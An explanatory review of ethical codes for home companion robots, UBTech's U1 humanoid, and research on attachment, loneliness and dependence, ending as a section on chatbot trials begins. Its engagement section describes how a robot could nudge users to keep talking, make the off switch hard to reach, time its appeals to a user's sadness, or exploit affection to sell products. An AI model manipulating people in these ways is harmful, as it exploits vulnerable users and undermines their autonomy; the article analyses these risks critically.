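# Ethical Principles for Home Social Robots: Attachment, Autonomy, Empathy and Their Conflict with Engagement Goals

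## Which ethical principles have been proposed for robots in the home?

A home social robot is a physical machine that interacts with people in their homes through speech, touch, gaze or displays of feeling. It differs from a phone chatbot in having a body and from a robot vacuum cleaner in behaving socially, although owners grow fond of robot vacuum cleaners too. Companies sell home social robots mainly for companionship and comfort, and often add practical uses such as reminders, games and lessons.

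Since about 2010, roboticists, philosophers and public bodies have drawn up ethical principles for home social robots. Three of these concern the robot's relationship with the person who lives with it: designers should take care over the attachments people form, respect users' autonomy, and respect their emotional needs. All three go back to a code that two American academics proposed in 2014, years before any robot on sale could hold an open-ended conversation.

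Pet-like robots have been on the market longest. Paro, a furry robot seal from Japan, and Aibo, Sony's robot dog, react to touch and voice without speaking. Tabletop companions for older people, such as ElliQ from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, talk, start conversations on their own and remind their users to take medicine. Children's robots, such as the small wheeled Miko, tell stories, play games and teach. The newest and most expensive robots are humanoids the size of a person, some with lifelike skin and faces.

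### A current example: UBTech's U1

The Chinese company UBTech launched a line of such humanoids, the U1, in Shenzhen on 30 June 2026. The half-body U1 Lite costs 119,800 yuan (about $17,600) and the full-body U1 Pro 169,800 yuan. The U1 Ultra costs 880,000 yuan in its female version and 990,000 yuan in its male one. Buyers of the Pro, which the trade expects to sell best, are paying for a face, a voice and conversation, since it can neither walk by itself nor do housework, as 杨 and 王 reported in *“机器人伴侣”订单火爆，却被吐槽“货不对板”* (2026).

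UBTech describes the U1 as an "emotional companionship" device. According to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026), the company responded to ethical concerns by saying that its robots are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". It also says the robot's software recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90 percent accuracy. In Chang's *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China* (2026), staff at the launch say that the robot keeps eye contact with its user and that the company sells it only to adults.

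By launch day, UBTech had counted 13,361 pre-orders, more than twelve times the number of full-size humanoids it sold in all of 2025. The figure is a weak measure of demand because reserving a robot took only a 3,000-yuan deposit, which was refundable for any reason until 15 July. Deliveries began in September, but the first known recipients were businesses. A column on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, *交付缩水八成，优必选给具身智能泼了一盆冷水*, dates the start to 16 September and names two car-dealer groups and a robot theme park in South Korea. 杨's *仿生机器人交付延期* (2026) reports that on 28 September customer service at UBTech's online shop still said the robot was on pre-sale and had not shipped, while the company said batches were going out in order of booking. By then, UBTech's finance chief had lowered expected deliveries for 2026 to between 1,500 and 2,000.

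One of those car dealers, Yongda, agreed in November to buy 400 U1 Pros for product demonstrations, sales promotion and customer service, according to 金融界's *优必选与永达汽车签约 400台U1 Pro订单金额超6500万元* (2026). None of these reports describes a U1 in a private home. Researchers have therefore learned about living with home social robots almost entirely from smaller, simpler machines.

### Riek and Howard's code

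*A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* (2014), by the roboticist Laurel Riek and the philosopher Don Howard, was written for the researchers, designers, engineers, product managers and marketers who work on home robots. Ethics committees review university research on human subjects, though even a thorough review may miss much. But Riek and Howard observed that most consumer robots in the United States needed little or no ethical review before sale.

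Several of Riek and Howard's cases concern people who come to depend on a robot. For example, a child with autism or an older adult may form a strong bond with a therapeutic robot, then lose it when the research project ends. Riek and Howard warned that this loss may cancel the benefit of the therapy or leave the person worse off than before, so researchers should plan for it. They also thought disabled people were highly likely to bond with robots that help them wash or move about, since human company can be scarce in such settings. They wrote that designers should consider whether to encourage or discourage these bonds, knowing that some bonding will happen whatever the robot looks like.

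The code's "prime directive" is respect for human persons, including their autonomy, bodily and mental integrity, and all the rights and protections that people ordinarily assume in dealing with one another. As far as feasible, a robot should behave "in a manner at least as respectful of human personhood as human actors". Designers can use this comparison as a test in situations that no specific rule covers. For example, a paid carer who pleaded with a client not to end a visit would be behaving badly by ordinary standards, so a robot that did the same would fail the test.

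Fifteen specific principles, lettered (a) to (o), follow in four groups:

- **Human dignity.** (a) "The emotional needs of humans are always to be respected." (b) Respect for privacy. (c) "Human frailty is always to be respected, both physical and psychological."
- **Design.** (d) Maximal reasonable transparency in programming. (e) Predictable behaviour. (f) Trustworthy hardware, software and data processing. (g) Indicators that show the robot's status in real time. (h) "Obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches) are required", though only "to the greatest extent consistent with reasonable design objectives".
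- **Law.** (i) Respect for existing law on individuals' rights and protections. (j) Decision paths that a court can reconstruct. (k) "Human informed consent to HRI is to be facilitated", HRI being human-robot interaction, and here too the limit is what is "consistent with reasonable design objectives".
- **Social considerations.** (l) Sparing use of the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person operates the robot. (m) "The tendency for humans to form attachments to and anthropomorphize robots" is something that "should be carefully considered during design". (n) Humanoid form and function are "permitted only to the extent necessary for the achievement of reasonable design objectives". (o) No racist, sexist or ableist forms or behaviours.

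To anthropomorphise a thing is to attribute human thoughts, feelings or intentions to it.

The principles differ considerably in force. Emotional needs and human frailty must "always" be respected, while predictability is only "desirable". Privacy, status indicators, the off switch (h) and consent (k) all give way where "reasonable design objectives" require it. It is odd that a code that opens with autonomy allows exceptions to the off switch and consent, the two rules that most directly let a person stop or refuse a robot.

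### How three principles came out of fifteen

In *Can you be my mum?*, Abbo, Desideri and colleagues (2025) based three scenarios for a pilot study with a talking robot on three principles from this code: attachment, freedom and empathy. They chose these because they found them the most intuitive and foundational for creating realistic scenarios. The choice was practical and does not imply that the other twelve principles matter less in a home, where privacy, for example, is clearly important.

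Abbo and colleagues' labels "attachment" and "empathy" match the principles they cite from Riek and Howard's code, (m) and (a) respectively. For their third label, "freedom", they cite principle (c), which is about frailty and does not mention freedom or choice. Elsewhere in the paper they explain freedom as autonomy and agency, and their scenario has a robot coach facing a runner who does not want to train. In Riek and Howard's code, that concern falls under the prime directive, and the closest specific rules are the opt-out rule (h) and the consent rule (k).

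The slip matters because frailty and autonomy often lead to different designs. Suppose an older man wants his robot to talk with him until two in the morning. A designer who thinks first of his frailty will have the robot suggest sleep or fall silent at eleven, while one who thinks first of his autonomy will let him decide when to stop. "Freedom" is therefore best read as autonomy, a person's ability to decide and act by their own informed wishes. (Engineers use "autonomy" in a different sense, for a robot that runs without an operator.) A home robot is unlikely to threaten this ability by force. It can do so more easily through a nudge, which is a prompt or arrangement that steers a choice without removing any option. Suggestions to go for a walk or to stay and chat a little longer are both nudges.

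Attachment, in the sense relevant to (m), is an emotional bond in which a person seeks the robot's presence, takes comfort from it and feels distress at its loss. The bond is one-sided because the robot has no feelings to return, but that need not make it harmful. Emotional dependence is the harmful form, in which the person relies on the robot for comfort or company, finds this reliance hard to reduce, and other parts of life suffer. Riek and Howard's rule covers both conditions with one phrase and does not define when attachment becomes dependence.

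A robot can offer only emulated empathy in response to a person's emotional needs. It detects the person's emotional state and responds as a caring person might, without feeling anything. Emotional deception means leading a person to believe, by words, looks or behaviour, that the robot has feelings it does not have. Philosophers disagree about whether a robot can emulate empathy without deceiving people in this way. Principle (a) does little to settle the disagreement, because a comforting falsehood might meet an emotional need.

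### The British principles of robotics

Before Riek and Howard, a group of experts in Britain wrote five "principles of robotics". The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, and its sister council for the arts and humanities convened the group in September 2010, and the engineering council published the principles in 2011. Most of the five treat robots as tools and products like any others. Under these principles, robots should not have killing or harming people as their main purpose, except for national security; humans, not robots, bear responsibility; makers must make robots safe and secure; and it should be possible to find out who is legally answerable for every robot.

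The fourth principle is the one that bears on companionship. It states in substance that robots are manufactured artefacts, so nobody should design them deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and their nature as machines should be transparent. The experts were thinking of robot pets and toys, among other things. They accepted that such a toy can give real pleasure and comfort to someone who cannot keep an animal, but they worried that a manufacturer could pretend to an attached owner that the toy has needs or desires, and charge for meeting them.

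Their remedy was that users should always be able to "lift the curtain", an allusion to *The Wizard of Oz*, where the great wizard turns out to be a man working levers. Riek and Howard took up this phrase but applied it to experiments in which a person secretly operates the robot. In their own principle (l), they therefore warn against "Turing deceptions", in which someone cannot tell whether they are dealing with a machine or a human. None of their fifteen principles forbids emotional deception in general. In (d) they ask for transparency of programming, which would do little for a person with dementia who believes that the robot misses her.

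The British rule is therefore stronger than the American code on deception, but weaker on almost everything else about bonds with robots. A robot could truthfully say every morning that it is a machine and feels nothing, and still become the only company a lonely man seeks. Its makers would have hidden nothing, so a rule against deceptive design would be hard to apply, but (a), (c) and (m) of the American code would all apply. UBTech's statement that the U1 is no boyfriend or girlfriend has the same limit. It usefully corrects a possible false belief about the product, but people can become attached to a thing even when they know what it is.

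### What such codes leave undecided

Neither document is binding. The British principles were advice from a funding body. Riek and Howard called their own text a preliminary sketch and hoped that professional associations would endorse it to encourage at least minimal attention to ethics. They wanted practitioners to take ownership of these questions and wished to avoid the impression that ethicists should tell engineers what they may do. This approach has some merit, because engineers who think about attachment while designing a robot can still change it easily, whereas outside rules usually arrive after the product. But a voluntary code works only on those who choose to follow it, and companies that don't follow it face no penalty under the code.

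Industry groups still publish voluntary guidance. On 4 July 2026, four days after the U1's launch, the China Humanoid Robotics Committee of 100 and the China Machinery Industry Federation issued a joint initiative on humanoids for emotional companionship. They urged companies to practise "technology for good", China Daily reported, and called for ethical limits on the technology and better protection of personal information, according to 钛媒体. Binding laws and technical standards are more recent.

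Principle (m) is also vaguely worded. It requires designers to consider attachment carefully but does not specify what they should do as a result. One company might study how people bond with robots to prevent harm when the product reaches the end of its life. Another might study the same research to make its robot harder to put away, and both would comply. Some latitude is defensible, since a therapist may have good reason to want a bond that a toy maker should avoid, but (m) alone gives no grounds for rejecting any particular design.

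The phrase "reasonable design objectives" raises a similar problem, because the maker sets the objectives. Principle (n) permits a humanoid shape only as far as those objectives need it. The rule would exclude silicone skin and a face with moving eyebrows on a robot that carries laundry. It excludes very little for the U1, because UBTech's stated objective is emotional companionship and a lifelike face plausibly serves it. The rule would meaningfully constrain makers only if someone else could judge whether their objectives were reasonable, and the code appoints nobody to do so.

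Last, the codes put the prime directive first but don't rank the principles below it, and the prime directive itself contains several values that can conflict. The man who talks with his robot until two in the morning has an emotional need, a frailty and a wish. Under the code, his robot's designer must respect all three, but the code doesn't rank them. A defender can reply that any fixed ranking would fail in some household, and that medicine also works with unranked principles. But in medicine, trained clinicians weigh those principles case by case, whereas a home social robot has to act on how its designers weighed them beforehand, for people they have never met.

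Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2019) argued in *The need for ethical principles and guidelines in social robots* that existing principles and standards for robots and artificial intelligence did not yet fully apply to social robots, and that principles should address the possible psychological effects of interacting with them. Riek and Howard's code is less open to this criticism than the British one because it covers bonds and emotional needs, but its rules on both are among its least specific.

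### Engagement

None of the fifteen principles mentions how much or how often a person uses the robot. This is usually called engagement, and companies can measure it in minutes, sessions or the number of days a person comes back to the robot. An engagement goal is a target for increasing that figure, whether the maker sets it or software learns it. Some engagement is necessary for any benefit, such as comfort or a reminder to take a pill, but problems begin when increasing engagement becomes the aim in itself.

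Such an aim gives a robot reason to work against all three principles. Attached people come back, so a deeper bond raises the engagement figure, as does the emotional dependence that (m) was presumably meant to prevent. Autonomy includes the freedom to stop, but the figure falls whenever the user switches the robot off early, which creates an incentive to nudge the user to stay or to make the off switch awkward to reach. The harm to emotional needs is less obvious. A robot that can tell when its user is sad can use this to comfort her or to find the moment when she is least likely to end the conversation, and the two may look alike from outside for a long time. The figure also doesn't measure what happens elsewhere in her life, so it rises in the same way under displacement, when the robot takes up time or care that would otherwise have gone to people, and under transfer, when she uses skills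 or sociability gained with the robot in her dealings with people.

The U1 has features that could serve either purpose. *“陪伴型”超仿生人形机器人首发订单量破万* (刁, 2026) describes a "proactive care" function that starts an interaction from what the robot senses around it, without the user calling it. UBTech also promises that the robot will understand its owner better the more the owner uses it, as 杨 and 王 noted. For a withdrawn person who never starts a conversation, a robot that speaks first may be the only kind that helps. The same function would also be the obvious way to raise daily minutes of use. UBTech has a possible commercial motive to do so, because data from real homes are scarce and valuable for improving robots, as 钛媒体 pointed out. However, Chang reported that the U1 stores user data on the device and does not upload them, which would weaken the motive if the company keeps to this practice.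 Which purpose the robot serves depends on how its software measures success, and a buyer cannot see this from the outside.

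## How do people become attached to a robot, and what do they gain?

People bond with robots largely through the social habits they use with each other and with pets. A robot gives a few social cues, its owner starts to treat it as if it had a mind, and over weeks of shared routine, liking can turn into attachment. Researchers know much more about the first steps than the later ones, because few studies last long enough to observe an established bond.

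### How a bond forms

According to a well-known theory called "computers are social actors", people automatically apply practised social behaviour, such as politeness, to any machine that gives social cues such as a face, a gaze, a voice or a response to touch. Boch and Thomas, in *Human-robot dynamics* (2025), a review of the psychology of social robots, cite a comparison in which people liked robots with animal features, or with just eyes and a head, better than machine-like ones. People can respond socially even to a robot without a face. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, mention owners who give their robot vacuum cleaners names and genders and alter their homes to suit them.

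A name and a backstory alone can also affect how people treat a robot. Boch and Thomas describe an experiment in which people watched a small robotic toy, the Hexbug Nano, and then had to hit it with a mallet. Participants hesitated longer when the experimenters had introduced the toy with a name and a backstory, especially if they were naturally empathetic.

In a doctoral thesis, Collins (2017) found that people felt more secure after an encounter with Paro, the robot seal, and that the gains were larger with intimate contact such as stroking. Some robots seem to need their owners. The review *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* includes a study of a parrot-shaped robot that hatches from an egg and grows up.

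In *Anime, Animal or Animal Crossing?*, Yip and Macdonald (2026) tested which faces and voices people warm to. They gave 24 volunteers augmented-reality headsets that added virtual faces and sounds to a Qoobo, a soft robot cushion with a swinging tail. The five faces were animal-like, robot-like, emoji-style, anime-style and a set of eyes alone. The sounds included cat noises, human-like vocal sounds, music and the nonsense speech of the *Animal Crossing* video games. According to the University of Glasgow's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026), the volunteers liked animal-like faces paired with animal-like voices, and ranked anime faces just as highly. Faces did more than sounds to convey emotion and create a connection. Human-like sounds were easier to interpret than animal ones, but people liked them less.

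The volunteers also said that reading the robot's emotions correctly was very important, yet how accurately they read them had little influence on which designs they preferred. A company that asks customers what they want from a robot may therefore not learn what makes it appealing to them. However, the experiment measured immediate appeal, which often fades. Boch and Thomas report a "novelty effect" with several social robots, whose users lose interest over a few weeks, but they add that these findings are disputed and depend on the setting.

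Shared history can sustain a bond past this point. In 2016, Huber, Weiss and Rauhala described attachment as the sum of a person's "cohesion episodes" with another person or an object. Van Maris, Zook and colleagues adopted this account in *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (2020). A cohesion episode is a joint experience with something that draws the two together, such as a shared preference, an attractive quality, openness or give and take. On this account, a robot that asks about the garden every evening and remembers the answers strengthens the bond a little each time.

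Memory and routine make such episodes easier to produce. In a study that Boch and Thomas summarise, 21 people got snacks from a robot over several weeks and reported more cooperation and a closer relationship when it personalised their encounters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) quotes users of BOCCO emo, a small talking robot from Japan. An 84-year-old man said its greetings at set times gave his life a good rhythm, and an 83-year-old woman said she felt younger when it called her by her first name.

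People may also differ in how readily they bond. Boch and Thomas describe a study in which three participants each lived with a robot called EMYS for ten days. The participant who was secure in human relationships spent the most time with it and enjoyed teaching it colours. The anxious participant focused on its technical flaws and wanted it to say hello when they came home, while the avoidant participant used it only for practical things. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, and van Maris and colleagues found no significant effect of attachment style among their 14 participants.

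The resulting bond is one-sided, which worried the roboticist Matthias Scheutz early on. In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, he argued that human emotional mechanisms evolved among creatures that all have them, so guilt and empathy normally keep people from exploiting those who love them. A robot has no such restraint. Scheutz had no real case to report, but gave the example of a hacker who takes over a household robot and uses its owner's affection to sell her products. The argument also applies without a hacker, because whoever writes the robot's software has the same access to its owner's affection.

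### Telling attachment from liking, habit and dependence

Suppose someone secretly replaced a woman's robot with an identical unit that had none of its memories. She would want the old robot back if she was attached to it, whereas if she merely liked it, she would probably like the new one just as much and would keep any habit of chatting to it over breakfast.

People also seem to become attached to particular robots outside the laboratory. After Sony stopped supporting its early Aibo robot dogs in 2014, owners paid other firms to keep their dogs running instead of buying newer models. Khan and Blagrove also cite bomb-disposal operators, who had no particular reason to treat a machine as a companion but turned down an identical replacement and asked for their own robot to be repaired.

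Such a swap would not reveal emotional dependence. A widower may be deeply attached to his robot and still see his friends every week. Another man may be less attached to his robot but turn to it whenever he is upset, be unable to cut down, and stop answering the phone. If we measured only attachment, the widower would wrongly appear to be the more dependent of the two.

Psychologists who study children and their parents use "attachment" more strictly than roboticists do. Mary Ainsworth, one of the founders of attachment theory, held that an affectional bond lasts, matters emotionally and is specific to one individual, whom the person wants to be near and misses when forced apart. It becomes an attachment only if the person also turns to that individual for security when frightened, ill or tired, and explores the world more confidently because of them. Khan and Blagrove agree with earlier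 reviewers that nobody has yet shown this for a robot. They also reject definitions that add up emotional episodes, since one part of a bond can exist without the others. For example, a robot may calm someone who would be just as calm with another of the same model. Their stricter terms would make research clearer but matter less for the ethics, because losing a robot can hurt whether or not the person relied on it for security.

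Most researchers measure attachment with questionnaires. Khan and Blagrove draw on a review by Mitchell and Jeon of 30 studies, all of which relied on self-reports. Nine used established psychological instruments, including an inventory of romantic love and a scale for rapport in customer service, and eight used original or unvalidated questions. Sixteen studies lasted less than a day, and only five lasted two months or more. Khan and Blagrove compare the results to those of asking people how they feel about cats in general instead of about their own cat.

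They also propose observing behaviour. A researcher could let people choose between their own robot and an identical one, measure signs of stress with and without the robot present, or record what happens when it becomes unavailable. The last test can be hard to interpret because distress at losing a companion can look like irritation at a broken appliance.

### Eight lessons with Pepper

Van Maris and colleagues ran one of the first field tests of older people's attachment to a robot. They recruited 17 residents of two retirement villages, excluded two for low scores on a cognitive test and lost one halfway through, which left 14 people aged 61 to 90. Twice a week for four weeks, the humanoid robot Pepper gave each person a lesson of five to eight minutes on the Seven Wonders of the ancient or modern world. A hidden experimenter prompted the robot to continue at the right moments.

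Ten participants had four lessons with an emotive Pepper and four with a neutral one, in either order. The other four participants met only the neutral version. The emotive version varied its pitch, speed and gestures to seem happy or sad. Everyone rated nine statements about attachment after the fourth lesson, after the eighth, and at a final meeting without the robot. The researchers had adapted these statements from a questionnaire on attachment to products.

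Five people showed low attachment, seven medium and two high. The scores did not change significantly over time, and Pepper's emotive behaviour made no significant difference to the overall scores. However, the group that had met the emotive Pepper agreed more with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper". The comparison group had only four people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

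The two highly attached participants had both met the emotive Pepper, and both already scored high after four lessons, or about half an hour with the robot. The interviews matched the scores poorly. Four people said they would miss Pepper, but two of them had scored low on attachment. Van Maris and colleagues suggest that these two may have been thinking of the whole experience and its novelty, though the questionnaire may also have failed to capture some attachment.

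From these results, van Maris and colleagues suggested that older adults might not be distressed if such a robot broke or someone took it away. That may be true of a robot that visits to give scripted talks, but it may not be true of one that lives in the home. Each participant spent at most about an hour in total with Pepper, on the researchers' schedule, and could not call on it at night or after bad news. The script left little room for the shared experiences that are supposed to build a bond. Thirteen of the 14 participants were also married or in a relationship and said they were not lonely, while makers often intend companion robots for lonely people.

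*Beyond Companionship* (2025) notes that short demonstrations capture first impressions but cannot show whether a robotic pet becomes a lasting part of someone's routine. The CNRS Ethics Committee (2024), which advises France's national research centre, called for large, long-term studies of how users bond with their robots and how this affects users' autonomy and relationships with other people.

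*A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026), the longest recent study in private homes, followed five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. Each lived for 18 months with RoBoHoN, a talking robot made by Sharp, and operated it herself with occasional help. The women enjoyed their conversations with it, and four of the five wanted to keep using it afterwards, so interest can last well beyond the first few weeks. But their scores on standard psychological scales did not improve consistently, and a wish to continue could reflect liking, habit, attachment or dependence.

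### Agitation and mood

Most trials of social robots' benefits have tested Paro in care homes. *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* reviewed 20 studies with 1,672 participants. Sixteen used Paro, nearly all took place in care facilities, and none ran for longer than 32 weeks.

*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) reviewed randomised trials of several kinds of robot, some with older people and some with children. It found 34 eligible studies, with 2,476 participants in 17 countries, and could pool numbers from 20 of the studies. The table gives the results in standard deviations so that different questionnaires can be compared. Positive numbers favour the robot, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a moderate one.

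| Outcome | Trials pooled | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 |
| Agitation | 4 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 |
| Depression | 7 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 |
| Stress and pain | 6 | 0.53 | −0.48 to 1.53 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 |
| Social and communication skills | 5 | 0.45 | −0.52 to 1.42 |
| Cognitive function | 4 | 0.18 | −0.62 to 0.98 |

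All seven averages favour the robots, but only the first is statistically significant. Kim and Jeon recalculated it six times, leaving out one trial each time, and it was no longer significant in five of them. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low for that outcome and very low for the others, and concluded that the evidence does not yet support routine clinical use.

An earlier analysis by Ong and colleagues was more favourable. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* reports that it covered 14 studies with 1,256 participants and found significantly less agitation and better mood, but no change in depression, anxiety or quality of life. The two estimates for agitation are close, at 0.38 and 0.32. Kim and Jeon had only four trials for this outcome, and they used a statistical correction that guards against false positives when trials are few. They also counted each group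 of patients only once per outcome, since a single Australian group of 415 had produced four papers. Robots like Paro quite plausibly calm some people with dementia a little, but nobody can yet promise this for a new patient in a new setting.

Any benefit from a robot may come partly from human help. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) attributes Paro's good results to structured sessions with trained staff, which few private homes can provide. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* tested the robot in conditions closer to those of a private home. For a month, 85 people with dementia in six group homes had one or three sessions a week with Paro, without health professionals to guide them. Caregivers reported significantly less burden in the three-session group, but the difference in the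 residents' own symptoms was just short of statistical significance. Every group used Paro, so the trial compared only how often people used it.

Paro is also a soft toy, which makes it harder to tell whether its robotic functions produce the benefits. Khan and Blagrove describe a large trial that addressed this by comparing Paro with usual care and with an identical seal whose robotic functions were switched off. The trial measured behaviour but not bodily signs of stress. An earlier study of two robot seals in a care house found improved stress hormone levels over a month, but it had no control group, so the change may have come from the attention and novelty.

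### Loneliness

Loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants, and people can feel it even in company. Two Cardiff University researchers therefore argue in *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (The Conversation, 2026) that a robot is unlikely to solve it just by being in the room. In their view, a robot's value depends on the quality of the interaction and whether it helps someone stay in touch with the people who matter to them.

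Murayama and Takase's trial of BOCCO emo is among the best tests of this in private homes. The participants were 73 people who lived alone in or near Tokyo and felt lonely. They were randomly assigned either to four weeks with the robot or to a control group that received nothing until later. The 68 who finished had an average age of 82, and 64 were women. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.7 points with the robot and by 0.6 without it. The difference of 3.1 points was statistically significant (confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). Well-being also improved, by 1.9 points on a 25-point scale, but depression did not change significantly.

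The effect is real but modest. Murayama and Takase planned the trial on the assumption that a meaningful difference would be 7 points, the size reported in an earlier Paro trial. Participants' contact with friends and relatives neither increased nor decreased over the four weeks, so there was no clear sign of transfer or displacement.

A bigger reservation is that trained human operators wrote BOCCO emo's replies. On duty day and night, they listened to each message and wrote an answer for the robot to speak, about five or six times a day per person on average. Family members could also send messages through it. Murayama and Takase think their findings probably extend to automated robots, because users of those describe similar experiences. But they also report that participants found the conversations authentic because people had written them. The control group received no such attention,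 so the trial cannot separate the effect of the robot from the effect of reliable, kind replies from a stranger.

Other results are mixed. Murayama and Takase cite three earlier randomised trials in care facilities, in which Aibo and Paro reduced loneliness but Pepper did not. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which those with an AI care robot improved more than a control group on loneliness, isolation and depression. It also includes a pilot study, without a control group, of 15 people whose loneliness fell after repeated meetings with the companion robot LOVOT. Changes in loneliness were not significant with the Korean companion doll Hyodol.

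Reports from a robot's users are weaker evidence than controlled trials. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* mentions that loneliness fell in deployments of ElliQ, a talking tabletop companion, but a fall among users does not show what would have happened without the robot. A maker's survey of its customers may also miss people who disliked the product, because they returned it or ignored the survey. In the BOCCO emo trial, loneliness fell by 3.7 points among people with the robot and by 0.6 among those without it, so a survey of users alone would have overestimated the robot's effect by 0.6 points. The error could be much larger among people who buy a robot at the worst point of a bereavement, because many would recover somewhat anyway.

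None of this shows that attachment itself causes the benefits. Van Maris and colleagues cite researchers who believe that a care robot must elicit attachment to be fully effective. *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022) recommends rethinking relationships with robots to keep the benefits of attachment and reduce its risks. How far that is possible depends on where the benefits come from. Murayama and Takase did not measure attachment, but they sorted their participants' comments into 42 items. Seventeen concerned emotional support and a sense of connection. The other 25 concerned quizzes and mental stimulation, help with daily routines, and contact with other people, which a robot might provide without a strong bond.

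## When does attachment to a robot become harmful?

Attachment to a robot becomes harmful if the person grows emotionally dependent on the robot, if the robot displaces human contact, if whoever controls the robot exploits the person's affection, or if the person suffers badly when the robot breaks or its service ends. These harms can occur separately, and each requires different evidence. A person can also be attached to a robot for years without experiencing any harm.

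### What would count as evidence

Repeated failure to cut down on time with a robot is evidence of emotional dependence, especially if the person's sleep, work or friendships have suffered, but missing the robot over a weekend away is not. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an activity gives, from "wanting", the urge to keep doing it. The two usually rise and fall together, so a person who wants something more and more while enjoying it less may be becoming dependent.

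Researchers can show that a robot displaces human contact only if they know how people spend their time with and without it. Using a robot for an hour a day is weak evidence, because the person may otherwise have spent that hour watching television. The best test would be to give robots to some people at random, or take them away at random from people who have them, and then count the visits, calls and conversations of those with and without a robot.

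Exploitation may not affect an owner's mood, since someone can be happy with a robot that persuades her to buy things she doesn't need. The evidence is more likely to be in the company's records of what owners bought or disclosed after the robot prompted them. Distress at losing a robot is easier to see, but only once the robot is gone. Researchers then need to follow owners for some weeks to tell a few days of disappointment from lasting grief.

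### The Qrobot trial

In *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a robot leaves the home. They studied Qrobot, a Chinese desktop robot shaped like the penguin mascot of Tencent's QQ messaging service. It has a small screen, a camera and a touch sensor on its head. It talks, tells stories, plays music and runs quizzes, including some about emotions. It is an ordinary consumer product, and the researchers gave families no therapy programme.

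The participants were 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who had already used Qrobot for up to three months. The researchers randomly chose 20 children to keep the robot. The guardians of the other 20 put it out of sight and reach for eight weeks. Guardians answered questionnaires about their child's social motivation (the drive to seek and enjoy company), empathy and anxiety at the start, after four weeks and after eight. Each time, the children took a test of emotion understanding, judging what people felt from pictures of their eyes. They also reported their own anxiety and depression, but the researchers treated these answers as secondary because the children were so young. At the start, 28 of the 40 needed someone to read the questions aloud.

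The study ended with usable data from 19 children who had kept the robot and 18 who had given it up. The table shows average scores and gives the week 8 differences in standard deviations. All five differences were statistically significant.

| Measure | Kept robot: start, week 8 | Robot withdrawn: start, week 8 | Difference at week 8 (95% interval) | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation (guardian) | 35.1, 30.2 | 32.8, 41.2 | 1.75 (0.99 to 2.51) | Withdrawn |
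| Emotion understanding (child's test) | 13.8, 13.3 | 13.8, 16.6 | 1.08 (0.39 to 1.77) | Withdrawn |
| Empathy (guardian) | 37.4, 34.9 | 34.8, 40.6 | 0.90 (0.22 to 1.57) | Withdrawn |
| Anxiety (guardian) | 37.8, 32.6 | 40.4, 40.2 | 0.92 (0.24 to 1.59) | Kept |
| Anxiety and depression (child) | 64.0, 40.2 | 69.2, 68.8 | 2.30 (1.47 to 3.13) | Kept |

The children who kept Qrobot became less anxious, while those who lost it made more progress with people. In interviews, guardians gave examples of both patterns. One boy who kept the robot could answer its questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his little sister cried. Another child retreated to a corner with the robot when guests came. Among the children who lost it, one began bringing picture books to his parents in the third week, and a girl covered her mother with a blanket and told her to rest.

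Meng and colleagues suggest that the robot may create a "comfort trap". A predictable partner that is always available calms a child, but it may also reduce the child's need to practise with people, who are harder to read. They present this mechanism as a hypothesis and did not measure it.

The trial found little sign of emotional dependence or lasting distress. One guardian said the child asked a few times where the robot had gone and adapted after about a week. Anxiety in the withdrawal group hardly changed. However, the families knew they could bring the robot back after eight weeks, and none of the children had owned it for long.

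The results on social skills are harder to interpret. All the children had used the robot before the trial, so the comparison shows the effect of keeping or losing a robot but not of acquiring one. Guardians reported that 16 of the 19 children who kept it used it daily or almost daily, but Qrobot kept no usage logs, so nobody can check this or tell whether heavier users did worse.

Eleven of the 18 guardians in the withdrawal group also said they did more with their child, such as reading or playing outdoors, and nine reported more time with tablets or television. The extra attention could explain much of the social progress. If so, parents might achieve the same by reading with their child more often and leaving the robot unused. The researchers did not record how families spent their time, so they treat displacement as an untested possibility.

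The guardians also knew which group their child was in, and those who had put the robot away may have been looking for improvement. The test with pictures of eyes is less open to this bias, and its results also favoured withdrawal. The withdrawal group had a longer average history of autism (20.8 months against 15.2), but adjusting for this barely changed the results.

Two results are puzzling. Social motivation fell by almost five points among the children who kept Qrobot, although their access to it had not changed. Their anxiety fell too, but if the robot had been keeping children calm, one would expect anxiety to rise in those who lost it, and it did not. The differences are also very large for this field. Kim and Jeon's pooled estimate for robots' effect on social and communication skills was 0.45, and small trials often exaggerate effects. The trial gives good reason to stop treating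 a child's fondness for a robot as a sign of social progress, but it is too weak to justify telling parents to take the robot away.

### Trials with chatbots

The largest controlled trials on dependence have tested chatbots, which have no body. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

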